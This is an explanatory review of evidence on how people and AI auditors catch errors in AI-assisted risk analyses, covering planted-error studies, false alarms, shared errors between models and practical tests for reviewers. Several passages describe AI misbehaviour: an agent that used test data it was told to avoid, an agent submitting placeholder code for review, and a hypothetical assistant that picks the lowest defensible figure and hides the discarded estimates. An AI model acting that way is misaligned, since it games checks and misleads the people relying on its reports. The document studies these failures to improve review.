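Reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without one, who found one error among the four of them. Of the 33 problems reported by the group with the agent, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The other 19 problems reported with the agent may include real flaws as well as false alarms. In one session, the agent reported a numerical inconsistency but withdrew the objection after the reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

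The developers also tested AI auditors on their own. They took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol then had to pick out the altered claims. The developers scored it with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged claims that really were altered:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

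With the research record, the auditor scored 0.965, so its precision and detection rate must both have been above about 93%. With only the report, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without the record must have missed at least two thirds of the altered claims. This is unsurprising, because an inflated accuracy figure looks as plausible as the true one to a reader who can't look it up.

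Auditors with access to a record can still miss errors if the evidence in it is hard to find. The developers repeated the test on a coding agent's files, which were less organised. In one case, the altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to judge it, a form of leakage. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was still in the files, scattered across separate experiments.

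### Why the two experiments disagree

Newer models probably explain part of the difference. The DiscoveryAgent study appeared in November 2026, two years after the last event in the ChatGPT experiment.

The two experiments also had different kinds of errors. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, the paper misrepresented the code and logs, so a reviewer could find an error by comparing the paper with them. In the ChatGPT experiment, many of the errors, such as a faulty merge of two datasets, were in the code that produced the published results. Nothing in the files would have contradicted the paper, so a team had to recognise that the code was wrong.

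Most method errors are more like the faulty merge. Suppose the hospital summary gives the chance of exhausting the fund as 0.26%, but the log of the final simulation gives 2.0%. An audit agent with the research record should catch that easily. But if the code leaves out the shared supplier, the log also gives 0.26%, and the report matches its record. To find this error, the auditor would have to question the assumption in the code, and the DiscoveryAgent experiment did not test whether it would.

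That experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the AI auditor from the effect of the full record, because one group had both and the other had neither. A group with the record but no AI would have shown how much people can do with the record alone, though an hour is not long to search a large record. A gap of 14 finds to one is unlikely to be luck, but with only four people per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The developers were also testing their own system.

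An audit agent found one real method error during the research. It traced some of the system's predictions to a download of the test data, which the developers had told the system to avoid. The developers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later steps. The leakage was serious and nobody had planted it, but the evidence for it was in the record too.

Other tests on real errors have had mixed results. City Journal describes how the economist Michael Wiebe found technical and coding errors that undermined a 2021 study of technology clusters and innovation. He then gave the materials to two versions of ChatGPT and to Refine, a tool for checking academic work. The tools caught several problems, including a key coding error, but missed many others. Wiebe did not test for false alarms.

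Some conferences now use AI agents to check whether a paper's code reproduces its results. At one of them, MLSys 2026, authors fixed or clarified problems that an agent had found, according to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026). In further tests, authors' answers on a checklist could influence which code the agents inspected or ran. If an AI assistant fills in such a checklist about its own analysis, a mistaken answer might lead the agent checking it away from the error.

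### AI reviewers on planted flaws

Four studies planted flaws in research papers or plans and gave the flawed documents to AI models working without a human reviewer. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that one of the main claims no longer held. Other models then read each paper and listed up to ten passages that might contain an error.

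In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, Alharbi (2026) planted contradictions in conference submissions, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract but 2.25 times in the results. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the submissions.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI reviews change when a paper's results, interpretation and claims are no longer consistent with each other. They asked for ordinary reviews, not for a list of errors.

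In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. AI models saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. The researchers repeated every comparison with the order reversed and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

| Study | Planted flaws | Main result |
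|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 errors that break a main claim | Best model (GPT-5) found 39.1% within ten guesses |
| Alharbi | 145 contradictions | Models found 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to cross-check |
| Dycke and Gurevych | Faulty research logic | No significant effect on the reviews |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 1,858 flawed plans, each beside the original | Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% (guessing gives 25%) |

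These percentages are not comparable with one another, or with the 29% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found. Xi and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by discarding any error that a model could find again after planting it. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 wrote survived to that stage. The newest models they tested also date from 2025.

In Alharbi's test, instructing the models to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures nearly doubled the detection rate. Dycke and Gurevych may have found no effect partly because they asked for general reviews, which also have to cover novelty, writing and much else. But even with the instruction, Alharbi's models missed 78% of the contradictions. Pixtral-Large found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, but without the instruction neither model found any reversed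 trends. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model never received.

The flaws in Tampered ML most closely resemble the method errors in risk analysis. They include comparisons that change two things at once, validation that assumes its own conclusion, and leakage. They are easy to overlook because the edit that inserts a flaw typically changes only 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words.

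Newer models do much better on this task. Opus 5 was right in both orders 77.9% of the time, compared with 43% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 averaged a higher 66% over single comparisons because it often gave the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other. A reviewer who asks an AI model to compare two versions of a risk model should therefore ask twice, swapping the order the second time.

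Models still sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice, which is worrying for anyone who reads polished reports. In one case, the flawed plan let information leak through image captions, and a model counted its openness about the leak in its favour. A model might give the same credit to an AI-written risk analysis that openly "assumes independent outages, as is standard".

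The 77.9% may understate what Opus 5 can do, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for other models, and their human reviewers judged only about 86% of the remaining pairs valid. But the task is easier than a real review. A model given the hospital simulation with and without the shared supplier only has to decide which version is better, while the finance committee has a single version and no hint of what is missing.

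### Reviews of simulation models

The study closest to risk modelling is *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*. Its 72 student projects used models that simulate something analysts can't observe directly, such as the number of people infected each day, and fitted those models to data they can observe, such as reported cases. Analysts also use this kind of model for financial risk. For each project, the course instructor had combined their own comments with those of about five students. Four AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the same reports and code.

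On average, each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the points in the human review. They were best at finding code that ran without error but computed the wrong thing. One disease model counted recoveries instead of new infections. In other projects, the program measured how well the model fitted simulated data instead of the real data, which made the score meaningless. Some projects assumed 365 trading days in a year, when there are about 252. In a risk model that scales daily price swings to a year, that mistake would overstate the yearly figure by about 20%, because the swings grow with the square root of the number of days.

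These are errors that a domain-adjacent reviewer would struggle to find. The human reviews, in turn, contained 271 points that all four agents missed.

| What the missed point concerned | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and story | 79 | 29% |
| Interpretation of results | 77 | 28% |
| Figures, tables and notation | 60 | 22% |
| How to improve the model | 40 | 15% |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | 6% |

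The points about figures and notation would rarely change a risk estimate, but some of the others could. For instance, human reviewers recognised when the data could not determine a quantity because many values fitted about equally well. They also noticed share prices unadjusted for stock splits. When a company splits each share in two, the price halves without anyone losing money, so a risk model that treats this as a crash will be badly wrong. The hospitals' shared supplier is a similar fact. Such points made up only 6% of the total, but the reviewers were statistics students and their instructor, not specialists in each project's subject.

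Three of the four agents had a checklist of good practice for these models. The checklist affected which problems they found more than how many. In one semester's 16 projects, an agent with the checklist objected about 13 times that the report did not compare its model with a simpler one. The agent without a checklist never raised this, but it was better at finding faults in code and data. The four agents did not differ significantly in how much their findings overlapped with the human reviews. One review with a checklist and one without would probably find more problems than two reviews of the same kind.

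The agent without a checklist also raised six or seven major points per project that were not in the human review. In case studies, the researchers confirmed that some of these were real errors, but they did not check every point, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

### False alarms

AI reviewers can object to everything when asked for criticism. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models short statistical claims, some valid and some containing an impossible number, and asked for a critical review. All six models criticised every valid claim. A human reviewer who checked only whether the AI had found a problem could not have told the valid claims from the flawed ones.

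Pradhan and Goley therefore measured how often a model named the specific fault. In one claim, a survey of 2,400 customers put the share who stayed with a company at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The correct width is

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. All six models explained this fault at least 95% of the time. Another claim gave a p-value from a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled data. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, so anything lower must be a mistake. The best model identified this type of error only 23% of the time, and two never did.

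The models gave too much weight to impossible statistics when the same claims appeared in a workplace chat with three other sources and the model had to give its own estimate. These statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. An assistant that summarises several risk reports could give extra weight to one with falsely precise numbers, even if it would detect the problem when asked to check that report alone.

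Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the exact faults to look for. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the source and 1 means adopting its figure, the checklist cut the influence of impossible numbers on GPT-5.4 from 0.48 to 0.26, but the influence of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. This is milder than the blanket scepticism that Pradhan and Goley conclude the checklist produced. They reason that every model that relied less on the impossible numbers also relied less on the valid ones. Two smaller open models relied more on both kinds with the checklist. In practice, a reviewer rarely knows in advance which faults to list.

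False alarms are less common when AI reviewers have the full paper and can make only a few points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers. They rated 82% to 86% of the criticisms from three AI models as correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper. They also read drafts from before peer review, which usually have flaws, so a sound report might well receive a larger share of false alarms.

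An objection can also be correct but unimportant. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewers. For the hospital summary, an AI reviewer might object that 100,000 simulated years are too few and that the model treats the outages as independent. Both have some basis, but simulating more years would barely change the answer, while including the shared supplier would raise it about eightfold. A domain-adjacent reviewer may not know which objection to pursue.

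Sorting through an AI tool's objections takes time. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5's first guess was right for only 9.0% of the papers, and its first three guesses included the planted error for 19.2%. Its full list, which averaged 8.5 passages per paper, included the error for 39.1%. A person would have to read about 22 flagged passages for each planted error found, though some of the other passages may have contained errors that nobody planted.

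Asking the AI to report only serious flaws should shorten the list, but the AI may then pass too many flawed analyses. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the AI reviewer looked only for serious flaws and passed most of the analyses.

### Do different model families help?

Using AI reviewers from different companies helps, but the benefit is limited because their criticisms overlap more than those of human reviewers. The three AI reviewers of the 82 papers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21.0% made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

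Part of this gap probably comes from the length of the reviews. The human reviewers made about nine criticisms each and the AI reviewers about four, and longer lists contain more unrelated pairs. Coverage, the share of points in a human review that the AI reviewers also raised, is a fairer measure. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points, and three together raised 46.3%. If each had an independent 26.9% chance of raising any given point, together they would have raised 1 − 0.731³ = 61%. So the second and third AI reviewers added some points but also repeated each other, as the human reviewers of spreadsheets did.

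Adding one AI reviewer to a group of people looks more useful than adding a third AI reviewer to two others. An AI reviewer's points overlapped with a person's only slightly more than a second person's did. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those points correct.

Studies of other tasks also find that models share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give 33% if each question had three equally tempting wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which is a reason to use models from different developers. But more accurate models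 share more errors too, so this may help less as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge from different vendors.

Some evidence suggests that combining AI systems helps. In Litvak's test, the systems together found many more planted errors than the best one alone. The two models in Alharbi's test had different strengths, and Alharbi suggests combining such models. But in both studies, a reviewer could find most of the planted errors in the paper itself. Reviewers from three companies may be no better than one at finding a missing fact, such as the hospitals' supplier, if none of them has the supplier contracts.

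In *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026), a climate research system, one AI agent analyses climate data and sends its code, figures and printed results to a panel of AI reviewers from several model families. The reviewers can accept the work, reject it or ask for changes. Some requests for changes were never resolved, and the agent sometimes submitted placeholder code for review. AI agents also tend to accept confident criticism even when it is wrong, so the developers told theirs to reject any criticism that contradicts the printed results.

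Besides AI reviewers, the system uses an ordinary program that scans code for known faults before it runs, such as filling a climate variable with random numbers when a download has failed. Pantiukhin and colleagues added the scan because instructions to the agent had not been enough to prevent such errors. A similar rule for risk models could flag every set of random draws with no stated dependence. It would raise many false alarms, but it would always flag the hospital simulation.

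## What can a reviewer test without being a statistician?

A reviewer who can use a calculator and ask an AI research assistant to rerun its code can apply nine useful tests to a risk analysis. Most of them would not expose a hidden assumption of independence. The surest way to expose one is to vary the assumption and see how much the answer changes.

Suppose an assistant simulates a million demands on the tank's two valves, treats their failures as independent, and reports that both fail once in 10,000 demands. The right figure is about once in 925 demands, because 10% of each valve's failures have a common cause.

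| Test | Errors it can catch | Would it expose the independence assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the headline figure | Slips, wrong units, misreported results | Only if the reviewer asks why multiplying is allowed |
| Find the lowest and highest possible answers | Impossible results | No, but it shows how much dependence could matter |
| Run a case with a known answer | Faulty code | Only if the case includes a common cause |
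| Use new seeds and more draws | Too few draws | No |
| Change one assumption at a time | Assumptions that drive the result | Yes |
| Try extreme inputs | Unused inputs, missing limits | Yes, if the reviewer looks at how failures coincide |
| Trace each number | Invented or misplaced numbers, guesses presented as data | Only if the reviewer recognises it in the code |
| Compare with observed events | Wrong failure rates | Only with enough records of both valves |
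| Have someone rebuild the analysis | Coding errors, unstated steps | Only if the rebuilder questions it |

Nobody seems to have measured how many method errors reviewers catch with each test. Some tests are based on mathematics, and others on official guidance or expert advice. EPA's principles draw heavily on a 1996 workshop of Monte Carlo experts and practitioners, so they reflect experience more than experiments.

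### Recompute the headline figure

The reviewer can recalculate the main result from the report's inputs with a calculator. For the valves, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which matches the assistant's figure. A mismatch could mean a slip, a wrong unit or a number copied from another run. If the report doesn't give enough inputs, the reviewer should ask for them before going further.

A figure that matches the product of the two valves' failure probabilities probably came from a model that assumed independence, so the reviewer can ask what might make both valves fail together. The reviewer can reproduce the hospital summary's 0.26% with one spreadsheet formula, 1−BINOM.DIST(4,20,0.05,TRUE), which is valid only if the events are independent.

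EPA asks analysts to report a simple calculation of this kind next to the simulation and to explain any large difference, which usually comes from a change in data or methods. Sometimes the simple calculation is wrong, as in the flood wall example, where using the average water level hides the damage.

The best evidence for recomputing results comes from psychology journals that adopted statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared two journals that used it during peer review with two similar journals that did not, covering more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values, including those that could change whether a result counted as significant, became less common much faster at the journals that used statcheck. Nuijten and Wicherts call the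 support preliminary because the journals chose whether to adopt the program, and a journal that does so may tighten other rules too. Nuijten also helped to write statcheck. The publisher PsychOpen has run it on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

A clean statcheck result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program skips anything it can't read. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that statcheck extracted 648 of 1,120 results from 48 articles that people had also checked by hand. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) found that a semicolon in place of a comma was enough to make it miss a result, and that it mistook many other statistics for chi-squared values. Böschen, who wrote a competing program,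 chose the test cases himself, so they don't show how often these errors occur in real articles. He also points out that statcheck will pass a p-value that the analyst should have corrected for multiple tests.

### Find the lowest and highest possible answers

A reviewer can calculate the smallest and largest results that the inputs allow. A reported figure outside that range must be wrong, whatever distributions the inputs have. *Distribution-Free Risk Analysis* (Gray, Ferson and Patelli, 2022) collects the formulas. For a sum, the reviewer adds the lowest values to get the smallest result and the highest values to get the largest. The smallest possible difference is the lowest first value minus the highest second value, and the smallest possible product of two positive numbers is their lowest values multiplied together.

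These calculations can give too wide a range if an input appears twice. Suppose hazards A and B each cause between one and three accidents a year, and the report gives A's share of the total, A/(A+B). Dividing the lowest A by the highest total gives 1/6, and dividing the highest A by the lowest total gives 3/2, or 150%. That share is impossible, and it results from using three for A on the top of the fraction and one on the bottom. The true range is from 1/4 to 3/4. A reviewer can still safely use the wide range, since any figure outside it is certainly wrong.

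Gray and colleagues also give limits for averages and for spread that hold whatever the dependence. If X and Y have averages E(X) and E(Y) and standard deviations s and t, then the average of their product lies between

E(X) × E(Y) − s × t and E(X) × E(Y) + s × t.

For example, a company might expect ten attacks a year, with a standard deviation of four, and a cost per attack of $50,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000 from year to year. Its average yearly loss must then be between $420,000 and $580,000, so an estimate of $900,000 would need an explanation.

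The standard deviation of the sum of two quantities lies between the difference and the sum of their standard deviations. If two costs have standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million, the standard deviation of the total cost is between $1 million and $7 million. If the costs are independent, it is √(3² + 4²) = $5 million, so a report that gives $5 million has probably assumed independence. Gray and colleagues say that risk analysts widely abuse this assumption, and mention analyses that treat a person's weight and skin area as independent.

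The assistant's figure of 0.0001 for the valves passes because it lies between the limits of 0 and 0.01. But the upper limit is 100 times the reported figure, so dependence deserves attention. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) recommends calculating such limits for whole distributions, because simulations that lack information about correlation can be too optimistic.

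### Run the code on a case with a known answer

The reviewer asks the assistant to replace the inputs with values that make the right answer obvious. If the first valve always fails, both should fail once in 100 demands. If it never fails, the answer should be zero. If each valve fails half the time, independently, both should fail in a quarter of demands. If the code's answer differs by more than the small variation expected from random draws, something in the code is wrong.

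The assistant's code would pass all three cases, because none of them involves a common cause. In a more useful case, the maintenance crew causes every failure, so the valves always fail together and the answer should be 0.01. The assistant must add a common cause to the code to run this case, which shows the reviewer that the original had none.

Software can give wrong results even when the analyst's own code is right. PBL warns that several Monte Carlo packages gave false results on computers that used a comma instead of a dot as the decimal separator. A known-answer test would catch this error, which a reviewer couldn't find by rereading the model. The case for such tests rests mostly on expert advice and common sense.

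Simulation-based calibration is a more elaborate known-answer test for Bayesian models, which start with a distribution for an unknown quantity (the prior) and use data to update it (to the posterior). A toxicologist might meet one in an analysis of a chemical's effects on many species. The test works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" value at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset in which that value holds.
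3. Fit the model to the simulated data and draw many values from the posterior.
4. Record where the true value ranks among those draws.
5. Repeat, say, 1,000 times.

If the code is right, the true value should fall in the lowest tenth of the draws in about 100 of the 1,000 repetitions, in the next tenth in about 100, and so on. A reviewer can ask the assistant for a bar chart of the ranks and check that it is roughly flat. Tall bars at both ends mean the model's intervals are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. If the bars rise steadily towards one end, the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

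Probability theory implies that the bars should be flat, but a flat chart does not prove that the model is sound. The simulated data come from the model itself, so a model that wrongly treats valves as independent will generate independent failures and fit them well. The chart will also be flat if the code ignores the data and returns the prior. The reviewer should therefore also check that the posterior narrows as the simulated dataset grows.

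### Change the random numbers

Next, the reviewer asks for a second run with a new seed and compares the counts. The two valves should fail together about 100 times in a million independent demands. As a rule of thumb, the counts from two runs of equal length should differ by no more than twice the square root of their sum. Counts of 96 and 113 differ by 17, which is within the limit of 2 × √209, or about 29. Counts of zero and three would also pass, but are far too small to support an estimate. If several results are identical in both runs, the assistant probably used the same seed.

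Quadrupling the number of draws should halve the random variation in a simulation's results. EPA wants analysts to show that both the middle and the high end of the results have stabilized, because the average may stabilize long before the rare, large losses do. If the high end never stabilizes, EPA advises looking at the quality of the data on extreme input values.

A reviewer can also use repeat runs to see how many digits of a result are meaningful. If the joint failure probability comes out as 0.000096 and then 0.000113, there is no point in reporting it as 0.00009637. Digits that stay the same can still be wrong. With enough draws, the assistant's code will give a value very close to 0.0001 on every run, whether or not that is the correct probability. PBL warns of "hyper precision", in which software prints many digits although the input distributions were educated guesses.

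### Change one assumption at a time

A reviewer can list the assumptions behind a result, then change them one at a time and rerun the analysis. Independence should be tested first, because wrongly assuming it can cause such a large error. In the valve example, if the reviewer asks the assistant to attribute 10% of each valve's failures to a common cause, the joint failure probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.00108. Raising each valve's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.015 increases the joint probability only to 0.000225. A reviewer who varied only the numbers in the report would therefore conclude that the result was fairly stable.

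The reviewer may not know what share of failures have a common cause, but can ask how large that share would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the plant accepts a joint failure no more than once in 2,000 demands. The assistant's figure is well below that limit, but the risk would reach it if 4% of each valve's failures had a common cause. An engineer who has never heard of a beta factor model can judge whether one failure in 25 might come from a bad batch of parts or a maintenance mistake.

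If changing an assumption changes the result a lot, the report should defend that assumption or give a range, although the change doesn't prove a method error. The reviewer can spend time on something else if the decision stays the same under every change a competent person might propose.

Changing assumptions one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, adding a third valve helps far less once the model includes a common cause that can make several valves fail together. So if a safety case depends on backups, the reviewer should keep the common cause in the model while changing the number of backups.

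EPA guidance strongly supports this test. The agency tells assessors to try different model structures as well as different numbers, and says that dependence matters most when the question is about the high end of the results. It also warns them not to drop an input from the simulation too early, and asks them to explain why they dropped it. Practice seems to have lagged behind. Ferson (1995) wrote in *Quality assurance for Monte Carlo risk assessment* that most practitioners admitted that ignored correlations, missing input distributions and doubtful model structures limited their results, yet rarely ran sensitivity studies to find out how much. An AI assistant has less reason to skip these studies, because it can do an extra run with little effort.

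### Try extreme inputs

Vose Software's *Error checking* recommends breaking a spreadsheet on purpose. The reviewer replaces an input with the formula =NA(), which marks a value as missing, and the error spreads to every cell that depends on that input. If the headline figure still shows a normal number, the input does not affect it. Perhaps somebody typed the result in by hand or linked the formula to the wrong cell. If the analysis is a program, the reviewer can ask the assistant to delete the input, then check whether the code still produces an answer. Both tests are safer on a copy.

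The reviewer then sets inputs to very high or low values and checks that the result moves in a sensible direction. A higher failure probability should never make an accident less likely. But the most dangerous value is sometimes in the middle of the range. In an example from Vose Software, a car shakes hardest when it hits bumps at its natural frequency, so testing only very low and very high frequencies would miss the problem.

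Rare events are hard to observe in a simulation, so Vose Software suggests temporarily making them common. It says that if two risks each have a probability of 70%, both will occur in about half of the scenarios. It doesn't mention that this assumes the risks are independent (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If they are dependent, both could occur in anything from 40% to 70% of scenarios.

To detect a common cause of valve failures, a reviewer can keep the original probabilities and look only at the simulated demands in which the first valve failed. In the assistant's simulation, the second valve also fails in about 1% of them. If a tenth of each valve's failures had a common cause, it would fail in 10.8%. The reviewer can then ask a maintenance engineer, "When you find one of these valves stuck, how often is the other one stuck too?" The engineer needs no statistics to answer, and may well know that 1%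 is too low. Making the valves fail more often would not reveal the common cause, because if each failed 70% of the time, both would fail in 49.7% of demands with it and 49.0% without it.

The reviewer needs to select these demands rather than force the first valve to fail. If the reviewer sets the first valve's failure probability to 100%, even a correct model may leave the second valve's at 1%, because forcing the failure does not make a crew mistake more likely in the model.

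The support for testing extremes is expert advice, in this case from a company that sells simulation software. The advice seems good, but nobody appears to have tested how many errors this method catches.

### Trace each number

A reviewer can trace every important number back to a document, a dataset or a line of output. The reviewer should also check which run the number came from and what it measures, because the digits may match even when the number belongs to another run or measure, as in many of the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

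Tracing also separates data from opinion. EPA allows analysts to use expert judgement, but warns that readers may mistake it for hard data unless the report labels it clearly. In a table of inputs, the 0.01 for each valve would look the same whether it came from 3,000 tests at the same plant, a handbook on valves that handle a different chemical, or an engineer's guess. When the data come from somewhere else, EPA recommends collecting at least a few local observations to check that they are reasonable.

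For a calculated number, the reviewer can ask the assistant to point to the lines of code that produced it. If the number is the chance that two valves both fail, the reviewer might find two lines that each draw a random number for one valve. Those lines show that the code treats the failures as independent, but the reviewer probably won't notice that it leaves out common causes of failure unless they are already looking for them.

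### Compare with what has happened

If the model predicts events that have had time to occur, the reviewer can compare its predictions with the records. Rae and colleagues consider it a serious flaw if an assessment gives a frequency well below the known one. For very rare accidents, as with the hospital fund, the records are too short to help. Rae and colleagues found only a few studies that compared risk estimates with outcomes, and those mostly covered frequent events such as component failures.

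So the reviewer should look for more common events inside the model. Joint failures are more revealing than the test records for each valve, which look the same with or without a common cause. Two joint failures in 1,000 recorded demands would be strong evidence against the assistant's model, because independent valves would fail together that often in fewer than 1 in 200 such records. Finding none would be only weak evidence for the model, because even with the common cause there is a 34% chance of no joint failure in 1,000 demands.

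Repair logs from similar plants may help more. Suppose they describe 50 failures of the first valve and record the condition of the second each time. With the common cause, both valves should have failed in about five of these cases, and the chance of finding no such case is 0.3%. If the valves are independent, that chance is about 61%. A reviewer from a related field may know where to find such logs and whether the mechanics recorded both valves.

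A good match between a model's output and past records is weak evidence for the model if the analyst used the same records to set its inputs. The hospital model gives an average of one outage a year because its 5% figure came from the incident records.

### Have someone rebuild the analysis

The test that takes the most work is to give another analyst the written method and the data, but not the code or the results, and see whether they get the same answer. A large difference could come from an error in either version or from a step that the report does not describe. EPA asks for enough detail to make such independent duplication possible.

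Reanalysis has exposed serious errors in published work. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, recall a paper by Reinhart and Rogoff that linked public debt above 90% of national income to much slower growth and influenced debates about austerity. Herndon and colleagues redid the analysis and found a spreadsheet error, missing observations and an unusual way of weighting countries. Correcting these substantially weakened the result. Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the calculations behind genetic tests meant to guide cancer treatment and found mislabelled and misaligned data, which in some cases put patients at risk. These examples don't show how often reanalysis finds important errors.

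AI could make rebuilding an analysis much less work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies five times each. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. For 82 studies, they could also compare its results with those of people who had reanalysed the same claims. The table uses Cohen's d, which measures an effect in standard deviations.

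| Agreement with the original study | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |

The AI's closer agreement does not mean that it was more accurate, because it had the whole paper, including the results, while the human analysts were free to choose their own methods. Holtdirk and colleagues told it to calculate every statistic from the data, but they acknowledge that it may have followed the paper more closely. Its estimates correlated moderately with the original ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the analysts' (0.11).

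Removing the methods section made almost no difference. Across all the usable studies, the AI came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24% of cases with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. It therefore seems to have relied largely on its own idea of how to test each claim. If so, a match between its result and a report's is poor evidence that the report describes its method completely.

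The prototype by Kubota and colleagues is designed to follow the text more closely. It turns a paper's description into code, runs the code, compares the output with the published tables and revises the code until the two nearly match. It also lists discrepancies, which can reveal undocumented steps such as how the researchers handled missing answers. Kubota and colleagues demonstrated it on one sociology paper. Aiming for the published numbers helps to find out how they were produced, but it could also lead the system to reproduce a mistake, so someone rebuilding a risk analysis should not see the result until they have finished.

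None of this research tested whether rebuilding a risk analysis from its written method exposes errors in the method. The ASSURANCE teams worked on the same plant, but each chose its own methods. In the valve example, someone who reads only that each valve fails once in 100 demands will probably draw a separate random number for each valve, as the assistant did, and get 0.0001 again. Another copy of the same AI model is especially likely to do this. Asking whoever rebuilds the analysis to list every decision the text left open would help. An entry such as "The report does not say whether the valves can fail together" is more useful to a reviewer than a matching number.

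### Errors that pass every test

An analysis can pass all nine tests and still answer the wrong question. The question was how often the tank will burst, but the assistant calculated how often both valves fail. The tank could also burst because of a cracked weld while both valves work. PBL notes that a Monte Carlo analysis takes the model's structure and boundaries as given, so rerunning it with new seeds or extreme inputs will not reveal that weld failure is missing. Comparison with past accidents might, if one of them involved a weld, but otherwise someone who knows tanks has to think of it.

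The tests also can't show that the assistant picked its result from many candidates. An assistant that tried every defensible source for the valves' failure probability and kept the lowest figure would still have a real reference, correct arithmetic and stable results. Changing the failure probability would show that the choice of source matters, but not why the assistant chose that source. Rae and colleagues list one warning sign, a result that exactly meets an external risk target. An assistant that selected its result more carefully would leave no such sign in the report, so the reviewer would need to see the estimates it discarded.

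## How should the analysis and its review be organised?

In the best-supported arrangement, tested code does the calculations, a person approves the method before there are results, and a statistician who did not do the work reviews the report. The evidence comes from an experiment with AI agents doing social science and from trials at medical journals, so it applies only indirectly to risk analysis.

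### The same model with and without constraints

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies in two ways, 100 times each. In both, AI agents proposed a research question, planned how to answer it, and wrote and reviewed a paper. In the unconstrained runs, each stage followed the last automatically, and the model also wrote the code that prepared the data and calculated the results. In the constrained system, called HLER, fixed code did this work, and a person had to approve the research question, then the method, and finally the paper.

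Three economists or quantitative social scientists judged each run by majority vote. They considered whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a causal claim (identification), and whether the text matched the results.

| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Question could be answered with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Identification was credible | 65% | 31% |
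| Text matched the results | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

In the constrained column, 35 runs failed on identification but only 16 counted as failures, probably because of how the runs were scored. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a paper because of a flaw, since the flawed claim went no further. They do not report how many runs ended this way, but at least 19 runs failed on identification without counting as failures.

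This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad analyses away from a committee, but it is a weaker measure of how often the system produces a usable one. At most 65% of the constrained runs met all three criteria, compared with 28% of the unconstrained runs. The scoring also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a person who claimed to see a flaw in every paper and refused them all would have had a failure rate of zero.

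Zhu and colleagues did not tell the judges which system had produced a run. But only a constrained run could end with a record of someone refusing approval, so the judges could have recognised those runs.

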